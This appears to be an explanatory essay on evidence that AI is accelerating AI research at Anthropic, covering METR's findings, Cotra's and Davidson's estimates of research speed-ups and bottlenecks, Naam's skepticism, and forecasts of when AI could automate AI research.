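Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the doubling to estimate how much faster the researchers must be working. Cotra is a researcher at METR but didn't take part in the investigation. Progress comes from both training compute and better algorithms, and training compute didn't grow any faster. For the overall pace of progress to double, algorithms must therefore improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She rounds this to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

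Research labour is also only one input to better algorithms. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up, so progressing two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. She raises the estimate to about tenfold because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. She means each researcher working ten times as fast, which would help more than having ten times as many researchers.

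Anthropic's staff reported a similar figure, about 12-fold, in informal polls on Slack. Infobae reports that METR regards those polls as very weak evidence, because staff answered with little thought and one person's speed isn't the same as the company's. Cotra's calculation isn't independent support either, since it assumes that AI caused most of the doubling. Its result also depends on how much algorithms contribute. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency 2.5-fold, as in the earlier example, algorithms would have to improve 3.8 times as fast to produce the doubling. Squaring that number, as before, gives a 14-fold speed-up of labour.

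### Can experiments keep up?

METR's report is also relevant to the dispute about bottlenecks. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) splits the feedback loop into three links: better models provide more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better models.

He thinks the evidence for the first link is now much stronger, because research labour seems to have grown a great deal during about two years' worth of progress on the index. The third link looks a little stronger, because some of the acceleration seems to have come from improvements becoming easier to find.

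A shortage of compute for experiments would show up in the second link, and he changed his mind only slightly about this link. The most extreme version of the bottleneck view is that extra labour hardly helps unless compute grows faster too. The doubling at Anthropic is evidence against that. But the need for experiments might still cap progress at several times today's pace, and a doubling is too small to test that. It also can't show what would happen if training runs stopped growing, because they kept growing throughout.

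Tadepalli's point weakens even the evidence against the extreme view. If compute for experiments at Anthropic grew unusually fast, then labour and compute rose together, so nobody has yet seen the effect of adding labour without adding compute. A company could test this by giving some teams the latest models and others an older one, giving each team the same amount of compute, and comparing their discoveries over several months.

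Davidson concludes that an explosion has become more likely but is far from certain. He adds that full automation of AI research would make progress much faster even if it didn't keep accelerating.

### Is the loop too weak?

In September, before METR's report, Naam (2026) estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He accepted that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expected very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies. But he argued that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, that better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown, and that there were no signs of acceleration.

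METR's report makes the last of these claims out of date, at least for Anthropic. It doesn't do the same to the others, because AI can speed up research a great deal without starting a self-sustaining loop.

Suppose research effort had been doubling every year, and better AI suddenly multiplied it by 3.5, the effect of tenfold labour in Greenblatt's model. AI's contribution then stays fixed, and effort goes back to doubling every year. Software at first improves 3.5 times as fast as before. But the extra research uses up ideas more quickly, so the pace falls to about 1.6 times the old rate after one year and 1.2 times after two. Progress would average about 2.2 times the old rate over the first year, which would look much like the doubling METR found.

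AI's help has to keep growing to sustain the faster pace. Cotra agrees with Naam on this, but expects the help to grow because the models keep improving. One year of data isn't enough to tell which of them is right. If Anthropic's progress were still twice as fast in late 2027 without compute growing faster, a one-off boost would be a poor explanation.

Naam's central estimate, a gap of a factor of five to ten, is also uncertain. He acknowledged that his case relied on limited data, that he could be wrong, and that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Published estimates of r would usually suggest a smaller gap, since many of them are near or above 1. The difference may come from how he accounts for the compute that research needs. Anthropic's redactions make that quantity the hardest to check.

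Human researchers are still essential. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw signs that it might soon. So the current speed-up comes from people working with AI. The models in which AI does all the research describe a later stage, and they may fail if choosing what to study is much harder to automate than writing the code.

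### When might AI take over the research?

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra reports that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and she thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models of mid-July had already crossed its early warning threshold, although METR agreed that catastrophic risks from those models were low.

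Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* summarises how the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts after METR's report. Its forecasters now all think that an AI able to take over AI research will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. One of them, Eli Lifland, had previously given 2030 as his median date. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

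Zvi is somewhat more cautious, and puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at a little under 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. OpenAI has set March 2028 as a target, rather than a forecast, for an automated AI researcher.

These dates depend on what happens to the speed-up. If progress stays twice as fast as before, the next two years will bring four years' worth at the old rate. If the pace doubles again each year, to four times and then eight times the old rate, those two years will bring 12 years' worth. If the speed-up fades as in the example above, they will bring only about three. METR's largest piece of public evidence is the slope of one index over one year, which fits all three scenarios.
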